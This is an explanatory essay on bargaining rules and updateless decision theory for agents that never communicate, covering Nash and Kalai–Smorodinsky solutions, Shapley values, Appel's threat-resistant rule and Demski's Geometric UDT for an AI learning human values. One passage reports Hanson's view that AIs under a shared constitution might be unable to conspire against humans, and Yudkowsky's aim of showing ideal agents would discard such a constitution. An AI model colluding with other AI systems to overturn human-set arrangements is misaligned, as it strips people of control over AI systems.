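How much an agent should pretend not to know also affects Oesterheld's other arguments. The millionaire objects to equal weights because she knows that she is rich. She might have welcomed equal weights before she knew whether she would be the millionaire or the beggar, and Oesterheld acknowledges that updatelessness makes Harsanyi's original position more appealing. But someone in that position may not know her own values either. The two agents at the cake machine always knew their tastes, so each could calculate its own expected utility on the first day. An agent that doesn't yet know what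 it will want has to compare satisfying one possible set of values with satisfying another, so it faces the problem of common units again.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a more ordinary example. Two brothers share a pizza, and one is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had made an agreement before either knew which of them would be hungrier, they would have chosen to give the hungrier one more, even though an equal split seems fair. The less hungry brother, if he is updateless, would therefore accept the smaller share.

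The post calls this intriguing but questions whether people should use updateless weights with distant agents. They may be unable to keep to such a compromise once they learn they are on the losing side. They also lack a true original position, because anyone who has thought even briefly about her values probably has some idea whether they will do well. This can break the link between the agents, because if someone commits to updateless weights expecting to benefit, her choice tells her little about agents who expect to lose. The post's ideal procedure sets the weights so that everyone gets equal expected gains, perhaps relative to their power. The post still allows for one kind of updatelessness, in which a person commits now to honour any past commitment she later decides would have been rational.

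Treutlein adds that updateless agents still have prior beliefs, and that a rational agent won't join a compromise that is bad for it by those beliefs. Let *q* be the initial probability that the cake machine makes strawberry. Agent 1 expects 4.4*q* from the original weights and 1 + *q* if each agent serves itself, so it should join only if *q* is more than about 29%. Agent 2 should join only if the probability of vanilla is more than about 29%. If both were 80% sure of vanilla from the start, agent 1 would refuse equal weights without learning anything more.

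## Which rule should fix the shares, and from what starting point?

Oesterheld's compromise gives each agent's values a weight, but nobody has settled how to choose the weights. Bargaining theory instead picks a division first, based on what each party could get and what each would have without a deal, and the weights follow from that division.

### Four ways to divide $100

Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. A's utility is the number of dollars it receives, and B's is the square root of the number of dollars it receives. The agents are linked closely enough that each can count on the other to follow the same rule. If A gets *x* dollars, B gets 100 − *x*, and the rules below give different values of *x*.

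**Equal money.** Each gets $50, whatever the money is worth to them.

**The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.** Each party's utility is rescaled so that the disagreement point is 0 and the party's best possible outcome is 1. The rule then picks the best division that puts both parties at the same point on this scale. A's best outcome is worth 100 and B's is worth 10, so

*x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10

Writing *a* for *x*/100 and squaring both sides gives *a*² = 1 − *a*. The positive solution is about 0.618, so A gets $61.80.

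**The Nash bargaining solution.** John Nash's rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains, *x*√(100 − *x*). Increasing *x* raises A's gain, which raises the product at a rate of √(100 − *x*), but it also reduces the other party's gain, which lowers the product at a rate of *x*/(2√(100 − *x*)). These rates are equal when *x* = 2(100 − *x*), so A gets $66.67.

**The sum of range-normalized utilities.** This rule uses the same scales as Kalai–Smorodinsky but maximizes the total, *x*/100 + √(100 − *x*)/10. An extra dollar for A adds 1/100 to the first term and subtracts about 1/(20√(100 − *x*)) from the second. The total is largest when these amounts are equal, which happens when √(100 − *x*) is 5, so B gets $25 and A gets $75.

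| Rule | A gets | B gets | A's utility, as a share of its best | B's utility, as a share of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $50.00 | $50.00 | 50% | 71% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $61.80 | $38.20 | 62% | 62% |
| Nash | $66.67 | $33.33 | 67% | 58% |
| Normalized sum | $75.00 | $25.00 | 75% | 50% |

If both parties valued money as B does, all four rules would give them $50 each. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference to the two exact copies who share a $100 prize before a coin toss, but it does matter when linked agents differ.

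B does worse under the last three rules because each extra dollar benefits it less than the one before. At an even split, moving one more dollar from B to A would raise A's gain by 2% and lower B's by only 1%. The Nash solution keeps moving money to A until another dollar would change both gains by the same percentage.

Treutlein lists four conditions that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share. Nobody falls below the disagreement point, no possible gain is wasted, rescaling a player's utility function changes nothing, and swapping the players' names only swaps their shares. The two rules differ in a fifth condition. The Nash solution satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the chosen division remains the solution when other divisions become unavailable. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies a monotonicity condition, under which a player whose best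 outcome improves should not get less, other things being equal.

The two solutions respond differently to a cap on A's share. Suppose a law forbids giving A more than $70. The Nash solution still gives A $66.67, because the law removes only divisions that the rule hadn't selected. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures A's gain against A's best possible outcome, which is now $70, so A's share falls from $61.80 to $49.66, even though $61.80 is still legal. People who think good prospects should count in a party's favour will accept this, but those who think a division nobody was going to choose should have no influence will reject it.

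### Paying for contributions

The Shapley value divides a total according to what each player adds to it. A player's share is the amount the group's total rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders of players joining one at a time.

Dai illustrates this with an advanced civilization that dumps its waste entropy into a black hole. The hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass, so owners of matter do better by pooling it. If Alice contributes 3 units of mass and Bob 2, their combined capacity is 25, compared with 9 and 4 separately.

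| Order | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 9 | 16 |
| Bob, then Alice | 21 | 4 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

These shares happen to be proportional to the masses because capacity grows with the square of the mass. If it grew with the cube, the total would be 125, and the Shapley value would give Alice 72 and Bob 53, while proportional shares would be 75 and 50.

The usual axioms for the Shapley value require that:

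- the shares use up the whole total;
- players who contribute alike get the same;
- a player who adds nothing gets nothing;
- the shares from two separate projects add up to the shares from both together.

Dai was unsure about the last one. He also noticed that players can sometimes gain by passing resources to each other beforehand. In the cubic case, suppose Alice has 2 units, Eve has none and Bob has 1. Alice gets 17 and Bob gets 10. If Alice first gives Eve a unit, all three have equal masses and get 9 each, so Alice and Eve together get 18 instead of 17. Under proportional shares, Bob would get 9 with or without the transfer.

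The Shapley value gives A and B $50 each, since neither can obtain anything alone. But the rule requires a total that the players can divide in common units. Agents who care about different things and can't pay each other have no such total.

### A bargain between agents who never meet

Treutlein models evidential cooperation in large worlds as a bargaining problem, although the agents never talk to each other. His main reason is that the agents must settle on some compromise, and a bargaining rule with plausible axioms might serve as a focal point, an answer that similar agents reach independently.

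In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on either person's goals. Every unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns that apply separately in each person's location, so *e* units spent in one location are worth √(2*e*) to him. If each serves only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each then moves one unit to the other's goals, Alice still gets 10, while Bob gets √2 + √8, or about 4.24.

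Treutlein's theorem on shared weights implies that such swaps run out only when both agents maximize the same weighted sum of utilities, which here means spending the same amount on Bob. But many choices of weights give efficient outcomes, some better for Alice and others better for Bob. Under the Nash solution, each agent spends about 1.85 units on Bob, which raises Alice's utility to 11.3 and Bob's to 3.84. Both can reach this outcome by weighting Bob's utility 1.92 times as heavily as Alice's.

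Treutlein prefers to derive the weights from a bargain in this way because maximizing the sum of normalized utilities can require one player to give something up and get nothing in return. Suppose player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to provide player 2 with 3, while the only act player 2 can offer hurts them both. The payoffs in his example give the two utility functions the same variance, so variance normalization weights them equally. The sum is then highest when player 1 makes the sacrifice. A bargaining rule that starts from no compromise leaves the players where they are.

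He considers the Nash solution a better focal point than Kalai–Smorodinsky, partly because of how it treats agents with the same goal. Suppose players 1 and 2 share a goal, player 3 has another, and the three have one unit of utility to divide between the two goals. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each goal half, as if player 2 didn't exist. The Nash solution maximizes the product of all three players' gains, which gives the shared goal two-thirds. This seems right if the players are independent people with a common cause. It is more troubling if agents can copy themselves, because an agent could increase its goal's share by making another instance.

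His other reasons are that the Nash solution has simpler axioms for many players and more support from models of actual bargaining. In the best known of these models, two players take turns making offers, with some risk at each step that talks break down, and their agreement approaches the Nash solution as the risk approaches zero. Treutlein also reports that Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers for Nash, though he admits this may be because Nash is famous and published first. He says the inference that similar agents elsewhere would settle on the same rule is a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a theorem.

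Agreeing on a rule also doesn't always tell each player what to do. Suppose each of two players can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and the Nash solution gives them 1 each. They could reach it if each produces ½ for both players, or if each produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other. If player 1 follows the second plan and player 2 the first, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets −0.5. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, and thinks the even split is the natural choice when they arise.

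### What beliefs would make them keep to it?

In a Nash equilibrium (not to be confused with the Nash bargaining solution), each player takes the others' actions as given, so it can't represent linked agents who treat their own choices as evidence about the others'. Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a shared set of beliefs about what all the players will do, in which their acts may be correlated. Under these beliefs, every act a player might take must have at least as high an expected utility, conditional on taking it, as any alternative.

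Take the prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payments, and suppose the players believe they will almost certainly both cooperate but otherwise both defect. Given that a player cooperates, it expects $3, and given that it defects, it expects $1. As the chance of defecting shrinks to zero, these beliefs approach certainty of mutual cooperation, which is therefore a dependency equilibrium. (The small chance keeps the expected payoff from defecting defined.)

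Correlation may not be enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a small group. In another of Treutlein's examples, a cooperator gives 2 units to every player, including itself. A defector gives 3 to itself and to each player who shares its goal, and nothing to anyone else. Each player is equally likely to have either of two goals. Even if everyone is sure to act alike, a player with one counterpart expects 4 units from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting. With ten counterparts, it expects 22 from cooperating and 18 from defecting, because the units it gives itself are a smaller share of the total.

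Treutlein generalizes a theorem of Spohn's to show that any plan at least as good for every player as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution qualifies, as do many other plans. In the two numbered rooms, where a lone defector collects $7 and mutual defection pays $1 each, every payment from $1 to $6 meets this condition. Linked agents can therefore hold consistent beliefs that support almost any division, so dependency equilibrium doesn't help them choose one.

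### How doubt shrinks the gains

An agent in a large universe doesn't know how many others share its values. Treutlein considers a large population with two types of agent, where each type has its own goal. Each agent thinks that any other agent is of the opposite type with probability *q* and of its own type with probability *p* = 1 − *q*. Each agent has one unit of resources, and the value to either goal is the square root of the amount spent on it.

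If each agent spends a fraction *a* on its own goal and the rest on the other, the average value an agent expects from another agent's spending is

*p*√*a* + *q*√(1 − *a*)

This is highest when *a* is *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²), where it equals √(*p*² + *q*²), compared with *p* if nobody trades. When *q* is ¼, for example, each agent spends 10% of its resources on the other goal and gains 5.4%. The last column of the table shows the results with logarithms instead of square roots and a billion units for each agent.

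| Chance that another agent has the other type | Share spent on the other goal (square root) | Gain from trade (square root) | Gain from trade (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square roots, gains fall roughly with the square of *q*. As *q* falls, an agent is less likely to have a trading partner, and any partner gives less because it doubts that the agent exists. Armstrong called this a "double decrease". With logarithms and vast resources, gains fall more slowly, because a small fraction of an agent's budget already provides most of what the other goal could get. Estimating the value of cooperation therefore requires knowing whether square roots or logarithms are closer to the truth.

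Doubt about whether agents of the other type reason in the same way makes their help count for less, just as if there were fewer of them. If agents are linked mainly to those who share their values, as DiGiovanni suspects, *q* is effectively small. The model also assumes that all agents have the same prior beliefs about the types, which is probably generous. Treutlein doesn't know how much of the result would hold without that assumption.

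### Where should the bargaining start?

All these results depend on the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if there is no deal. Suppose A and B will toss a coin for the whole $100 if they can't agree. A's expected utility without a deal is then 50, and B's is half of √100, or 5. The Nash solution maximizes (*x* − 50)(√(100 − *x*) − 5), and A's share drops from $66.67 to $63.08. If A already holds the $100 and may keep it, the disagreement point is $100 for A and nothing for B. No division makes A better off, so under a bargaining rule A keeps everything. The rule can't settle whether a winner should share, because applying it requires first choosing whether to measure gains from before the toss or after it.

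It is unclear what the disagreement point represents for agents who never negotiate, since they have no negotiations that could fail. A natural candidate is the Nash equilibrium, in which each agent pursues its own values as if its choice were no evidence about anyone else's. Treutlein thinks the agents would plausibly do this if their decisions weren't linked.

Nash himself proposed another starting point in 1953. Each player first announces what it will do if there is no deal, knowing that the bargain will start from there. At the threat point, no player could get a better bargain by announcing something else. One of Treutlein's examples amounts to a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player can also attack (the first player's payoff comes first in each cell):

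| | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| First defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If bargaining starts from mutual defection, which is the Nash equilibrium, the Nash solution gives each player 4. If it starts from the threat point, where the first player gets −3 and the second gets 2, the solution gives the first player an average of 2.5 and the second 4.75, through a lottery between two of the outcomes. Compared with mutual defection, attacking would lower the second player's payoff by only 1 but the first player's by 6, so the first player accepts 2.5 even though it would get 3 if both defected.

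This deal is still a dependency equilibrium, so the first player could consistently expect to be attacked if it refuses. But Treutlein doubts that threats belong in a compromise between distant agents. The threat point assumes that players can commit to acts they would rather not carry out, and rational agents should arguably refuse to reward such commitments. Agents who never communicate also don't make explicit threats. He doesn't dismiss the idea entirely, though, because he models these agents as bargainers even though they don't bargain explicitly.

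### When some of the agents prefer a smaller deal

A bargain among everyone can also fail because a subgroup would do better alone. Game theorists say a division is stable, or in the core, if no group of players could leave and guarantee each of its members more.

Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can be unstable. Three players each get 3 if they serve only themselves. Players 1 and 2 can help each other and get 5 each, while player 3 stays at 3. They can also help player 3, but player 3 can do very little for them. Starting from 3 each, the Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Player 3 contributes nothing to this compromise and gains the most from it, so players 1 and 2 have good reason to leave. Kalai–Smorodinsky has the same problem, because it rewards player 3 for having the highest possible payoff. A stable division exists, in which players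 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 3.

Whether a stable division exists in general depends partly on what the remaining players do when a group leaves. Treutlein proves that one always exists if utilities are sums of separate contributions and the departing players must allow for the worst that the remaining players might do in some efficient compromise among themselves. The second condition excludes pure threats, since the remaining players harm someone only when it serves the members of some group.

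If outsiders instead return to the Nash equilibrium, there may be no stable division. In his second example, the equilibrium gives players 1 and 2 a payoff of 5 each and player 3 a payoff of 15, because player 3 benefits from what the others do for themselves. Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by serving a goal they share, which reduces player 3's payoff to 5. All three could agree on 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone than the equilibrium, but players 1 and 2 would leave to get their 8. A stable division would have to give players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, and no combination of actions does.

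Treutlein considers this a strong argument against starting from the Nash equilibrium. He proposes to start each player at the most it can get on its own when the others form the efficient compromise that is worst for it, and says this leads to a stable solution. But in his first example this rule puts everyone at 3 again, so the Nash solution is the same as before and players 1 and 2 still want to leave. A starting point in the core would work, since nobody can end up below it. But the players would then have to choose among stable divisions before bargaining, which is much the same problem.

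### Ten agents and a pie

In 2009, Yudkowsky listed some problems that he couldn't solve with TDT, including a similar puzzle he had heard from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who got nothing, and keep a quarter each for themselves. This new majority of six are all better off than before. But two of the agents with an eighth can now join the four whom this deal left out, and split the pie equally among the six.

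The process never has to end. In any division, the six smallest shares add up to at most 60% of the pie, so their owners can vote to take the whole pie and all get more. Even an equal split can be overturned, since any six agents can raise their shares from 10% to almost 17%. A commenter pointed out that game theorists call this an empty core. Treutlein's existence theorem doesn't apply, because in his model each player controls its own contribution, whereas here a majority controls the entire pie.

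Three agents are enough to produce the cycle. If A and B agree to take 50% each, C can offer B 55% and keep 45%. A can then offer C 50%, and B can respond by offering A 55%. One commenter argued for equal thirds, reasoning that each player can expect a third on average if bargaining stops at an arbitrary moment. Others pointed out that the outcome depends on the rules, including who speaks first and how much players lose by delaying. With alternating offers, for example, a more patient player may get a larger share.

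The Shapley value gives each of the ten agents a tenth, since their positions are identical. This division is fair, but six of them could still vote for a different one. Exact copies have a better reason to accept equal shares. If all ten run the same program on the same input, they can adopt the policy of voting for equal shares and refusing every side deal. A copy that considers joining a majority of six has to suppose that the others reason the same way, and it is no more likely than they are to be among the six. With square-root utility, a certain tenth of the pie gives a copy a utility of about 0.32, while a 60% chance of a sixth gives an expected utility of about 0.24. The argument is weaker for agents who can tell themselves apart and want different things, because a program could then favour six particular positions.

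Hanson concluded from the cycle that if humans and AIs lived under one constitution, the AIs might be unable to conspire against the humans, because every new arrangement would be open to challenge by another. Yudkowsky didn't intend to rely on this. He wanted a formal theory of how ideal agents would settle such cases, partly to show that these agents would get rid of the old constitution.

### A rule that ignores threats

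Appel, who posts on LessWrong as Diffractor, looked for a bargaining rule that gives nobody an incentive to acquire weapons. Appel began with the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), a rule for players who can pay one another. Two players choose the acts with the largest total payoff and split it evenly, then adjust the split according to an imaginary contest. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes this as a contest in which each player tries to maximize their own utility minus their opponent's. An act that hurts the opponent can therefore improve a player's position even if it also hurts the player.

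Suppose the payoffs in the game with the attack are in dollars. The largest total payoff is $8. Without the attack, the contest is even, so the CoCo value gives each player $4. With the attack, the second player wins the contest by $5, so the first player gets $1.50 and the second gets $6.50.

Appel's ROSE value replaces the contest with a measure of how much each player could extract by moving first. The first mover commits to an act, then pays the other just enough to choose the reply that is best for both together, instead of the reply that is best for itself alone. The first mover's extractable surplus is the resulting total minus what the other would have got by pleasing itself. If *T* is the largest total and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the most that each can extract, player 1 gets

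*T*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2

and player 2 gets the rest.

If the second player moves first and defects, the first player could get $3 by defecting too. If the first player cooperates instead, the total rises to $7, so the second player can extract $4. If the second player attacks, the first player's best selfish outcome falls to −$3 and the total falls to −$1, so the second player can extract only $2. Attacking lowers the first player's fallback by $6 but the total by $8, so the second player does best to ignore its weapon. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are then both $4, and each player receives $4.

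If Bob can act and Alice can only pay him, the rule becomes very simple. Bob gets what he would have had by doing whatever suits him best, and Alice gets the rest of the largest total. Appel proves that this is the only division that satisfies five conditions:

- Each player gets at least what it can guarantee alone.
- No gains go to waste.
- Duplicate actions change nothing.
- Bob never loses by having more options.
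- Buttons that destroy the other player's utility, at no cost and no benefit to whoever presses them, change nothing.

The protection covers only harm that Bob has no wish to do. If he enjoyed hurting Alice more than anything else he could do, his best selfish outcome would be higher, and she would have to give him more.

For larger groups, Appel first combined the two-player rule with the Shapley value, but found that the combination failed in an example with a bomb in a house. The bomb counts as a player that loses 1 unit if it doesn't explode, and one dollar is enough to compensate it. The combined rule gives the bomb almost −1, but it can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it explodes. Appel later found a version that gives every player at least what it can secure alone. This version still doesn't resist every kind of conditional threat, and without money it can produce several solutions,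 so the players have to bargain over which one to use.

One commenter tested the rule on a baker. Once Bob has baked a loaf, he can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, so the best he can do selfishly is get nothing, and she owes him a cent. If he phones her before spending $1 on ingredients, he can still keep the dollar, so she has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she can promise to pay him $2.02 if she buys it. The price of the loaf depends on whether they apply the rule before or after he bakes it.

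## Can a policy protect the possible selves it would sacrifice?

UDT selects the policy with the highest average value under the agent's prior beliefs, but that policy may give no benefit to an instance in one of the positions the agent might occupy. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) tries to prevent this by treating the hypotheses in the agent's prior as parties to a bargain and looking for a policy that is at least as good under each hypothesis as updating would have been.

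### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's example, an AI has to learn whether humans value puppies ("puppy-world") or rainbows ("rainbow-world"), and its prior gives each a 50% chance. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI can tell which world it is in. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 in rainbow-world and nothing in puppy-world. Filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 in puppy-world and nothing in rainbow-world.

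| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make whichever humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT agent chooses the last policy. It never changes its prior, but its policy responds to what it observes, so it behaves as if it had learned.

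In the second version, each hypothesis also concerns what happens in the other world. If humans value rainbows, they value rainbows in puppy-world just as much, and the same is true of puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Appel.

| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
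| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now recommends making only rainbows. If humans in fact love puppies, the AI will know this within three seconds and still make none.

Demski argues that values in one world can depend on events in another that doesn't exist, because a single world can contain facts about what would have happened elsewhere. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics presumably includes a good enough description of both. The Game of Life is a simple rule for cells on a grid, and people who care about its patterns whether or not any computer is running it already have values of this kind. Beliefs can have the same effect. Someone who cares only about puppy-world still has a stake in rainbow-world if she believes that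 Omega creates or destroys puppies in her world according to what the AI would do in rainbow-world.

The problem can arise even if each hypothesis assigns less value to the other world than to its own. Let *w* be the value of a rainbow or puppy in the other world, as a fraction of its value at home. Always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + *w*) on average, and making whichever one humans value is still worth 95, so UDT always makes rainbows once *w* exceeds 0.9. If a universe of puppies were worth only 10, the threshold would be 0.1.

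The designers could give such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well fit them. When Demski suggested calling the other hypotheses "nice neighbors", a commenter made much the same point, objecting that such neighbors don't care if everyone around them is being tortured. Another commenter proposed telling the AI to satisfy the values it observes locally rather than everywhere. That would restore the first table, but only by overruling humans who care about other worlds.

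### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski's alternative starts from the policy that an agent would follow if it did update. This is the disagreement point, and he calls it π_b. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes the product

∏ᵢ [E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, π) − E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, π_b)]

Each term is the gain in expected utility from following π instead of π_b if hypothesis *H*ᵢ is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution with hypotheses in place of people. Demski says he chose it mostly out of habit and that other rules might work too.

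In the second table, an agent that updates makes whichever good humans value, so the disagreement point is 90 for the puppy hypothesis and 100 for the rainbow hypothesis. Making only rainbows would raise the second figure by 100 but lower the first by 90, so the bargain rules it out. Mixed policies don't help either. Suppose the AI fills a fraction *x* of puppy-world and a fraction *y* of rainbow-world with puppies, and the rest of each with rainbows. The result is worth 90(*x* + *y*) if humans value puppies and 100(2 − *x* − *y*) if they value rainbows. The starting policy has *x* + *y* = 1. Raising the sum harms the rainbow hypothesis and lowering it harms the puppy hypothesis, so there are no gains from trade and the starting policy stands. (Making whichever good humans don't value gives the same two figures, so the agent needs to favour the starting policy in a tie.)

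Trade becomes possible if each world is better at making the other's good. Suppose puppy-world can produce 60 units of puppies or 100 of rainbows, and rainbow-world can produce 60 units of rainbows or 100 of puppies. Each unit is worth 1 under the hypothesis that values it, whichever world it is in.

| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
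| Each world makes its own good | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Each world makes the other's good | 100 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Both worlds make puppies | 160 | 0 | excluded |
| Both worlds make rainbows | 0 | 160 | excluded |

Swapping raises both figures from 60 to 100, so it is the bargaining outcome. An instance in puppy-world then makes rainbows, even though it knows humans there value puppies. Under that hypothesis, the humans also care about the 100 units of puppies the AI would have made in rainbow-world, and they value those more than the 60 units they gave up.

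With even odds, ordinary UDT also chooses to swap, because swapping averages 100 and making a single good in both worlds averages 80. But if the prior gives rainbow-world a probability of 70%, making only rainbows is worth 0.7 × 160, or 112, so UDT does that instead. The product of gains doesn't depend on these odds, so the bargain still selects the swap. UDT would also choose the swap if its prior gave rainbow-world any probability between 37.5% and 62.5%.

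Demski argues that his proposal is still a form of UDT, using the general result that a policy with no possible Pareto improvement maximizes expected utility for some prior. He calls this the fair prior, and the agent's actual beliefs the honest prior. The agent acts on the fair prior, but it needs the honest one to work out what it would do if it updated.

He also suggests raising each term of the product to the power of its hypothesis's probability. At 70%, rainbow-world would devote 92% of its resources to puppies and 8% to rainbows. The outcome is worth 92 if humans value puppies and 104.8 if they value rainbows, so the likelier hypothesis does better but the other still gains. The exponents also make the result depend less on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. Splitting one hypothesis into two identical halves would double its influence on the plain product, but with the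 exponents, the halves together count as much as the original.

### Where the formula fails

One commenter noticed that two negative gains multiply to a positive number. In the first puppies-and-rainbows table, making whichever good humans don't value lowers the two figures by 90 and 100, which gives a product of 9,000. Every other policy in the table has a product of zero, so an agent that followed the formula alone would pick the worst policy available. Bargaining theorists normally prevent this by excluding any policy that falls below the disagreement point under some hypothesis, and the commenter thought this exclusion was easy to assume.

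The same commenter worried that the exponents would favour unlikely hypotheses when gains were smaller than 1. This isn't a problem, because measuring a hypothesis's gains in smaller units multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Exactly opposed hypotheses cause more trouble. Suppose the prior also includes two hypotheses, that humans want as much blue paint as possible and that they want as little as possible. Any policy that is better under one is worse under the other, so the bargain allows only policies that leave both unchanged. Both gains are then zero, which makes the whole product zero. The agent becomes indifferent between swapping puppies for rainbows and not swapping them, even though swapping would harm nobody. A commenter asked whether ignoring the opposed pair would be a Pareto improvement, and Demski agreed that it seemed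 so.

Leaving the pair out of the product would solve this example. It wouldn't help if every hypothesis had an exact opposite, because no policy could then improve on the starting point without harming some hypothesis. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. He suggests the agent might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which designers would choose so that it very probably includes the true human values. The designers would then have to decide which possible values to leave unprotected.

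### Is it wrong to make only rainbows?

Another commenter questioned whether there was anything to fix. If the location of the rainbows or puppies doesn't matter under either hypothesis, the AI gains nothing by finding out which world it is in, and should make whichever takes fewer resources. On this view, the second table shows UDT working correctly.

Demski distinguishes two meanings of "50% puppies, 50% rainbows". If the phrase is the best description of what people want, he agrees that the AI should make only rainbows. But if people have true values that they can't yet identify, he thinks the AI should serve those values, whichever they turn out to be. He compares this to a statistician who assumes a population has some true average and looks for a method with guaranteed accuracy, whatever that average is.

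The commenter replied that this doesn't help if people are also sure that their true values, whatever they are, apply to both worlds. Demski told him that "you know Geometric UDT is better according to your true values, whatever they are!" This is true of the trading example when the alternative is an AI that updates, but not of the second table when the alternative is making only rainbows. There the bargain gives people 90 instead of nothing if they value puppies, but only 100 instead of 200 if they value rainbows, so it limits how badly things can go but lowers the average.

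In an earlier draft of his reply, Demski concedes that the argument for having the AI learn human values relies on those values not extending to other worlds. He mentions Knightian uncertainty, where people can't assign probabilities, as another possible justification, though he says it isn't the one he had in mind. Someone who couldn't assign probabilities to the two hypotheses might compare policies by their worst results, and so prefer a policy whose worst result is 90 to one whose worst result is zero.

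The proposal also reopens the argument from reflective consistency, on which UDT's defenders rely. In the trading example with 70% odds, an agent that trusts its honest prior expects 112 from ordinary UDT and 100 from the bargain, so it would apparently drop the bargain if it could rewrite itself. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers a similar objection from an imaginary critic, who says that UDT does worse in one situation only when it has a good reason, namely that it expects to do better in others. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. People who don't yet know which prior they endorse have reason not to commit to the first one they write down.

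### Priors that need revising

Demski presents Geometric UDT as an explicit model of some earlier ideas about unreliable priors. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that may not have thought of an important possibility. In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor that knows what she will do and chooses first. She loses 1 if she swerves after the predictor has driven straight on, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she never will, so she plans never to swerve.

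The predictor then drives straight on, and Alice realizes for the first time that it might be a "crazy" one that never swerves. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of this possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior. Suppose Alice is open-minded and should have given a crazy predictor probability *p*. Never swerving is then worth −10*p* and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 10%. She uses the new prior without updating it on the predictor having just driven on.

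Open-mindedness leaves her open to exploitation, because a normal predictor can foresee all this. It can drive straight on to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will then swerve. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this sort of exploitation, and they prefer that it follow the best policy.

Demski's 2024 essay extends the worry to possibilities the agent has thought of but gives too much weight. Suppose a UDT agent's prior gave it an even chance of being on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to behave elsewhere as if they updated. On Earth, the agent faces Nesov's counterfactual mugging, in which a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950. If the lizards offer more than that for a policy of refusing, the agent refuses, however certain it has become that it is on Earth.

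One commenter argued that this problem isn't unique to UDT, since an agent that updates might also believe that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can change such an agent's mind about the god. Evidence that a UDT agent is on Earth doesn't change the weight the agent gives the lizards, because only their prior probability matters.

He credits Appel and Scott Garrabrant with the suggestion that hypotheses could bargain. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title phrase for methods that tend to maximize a geometric average, which multiplies values together instead of adding them. The ordinary average of 0 and 200 is 100, but their geometric average is the square root of 0 × 200, which is zero. The geometric average of 90 and 100 is about 94.9. Using a geometric average therefore penalizes any policy that leaves one party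 with nothing. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that taking the root doesn't change which option has the highest product, so the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of gains, also maximizes their geometric average. *The Geometric Expectation* interprets this as a choice by someone who doesn't know which of the parties she is.

Garrabrant had already applied such a bargain across possible worlds. *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality* summarizes his example, in which one part of a person wants to improve the world and another wants to play video games. The two parts agree that she will mostly work in worlds where she is unusually well placed to help, and mostly play in the others. Demski says the connection with his own proposal is a bit weak, because his agent still maximizes expected utility for some prior, which geometric rationality doesn't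 require.

### Which possible selves count separately?

A bargain between hypotheses can also limit how much an agent pays Omega. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, the agent starts with $500 and a coin is tossed once. After tails, Omega asks for $100 up to five times. After heads, the agent gets $10,000 for each payment it would have made after tails.

| Payments | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product |
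|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
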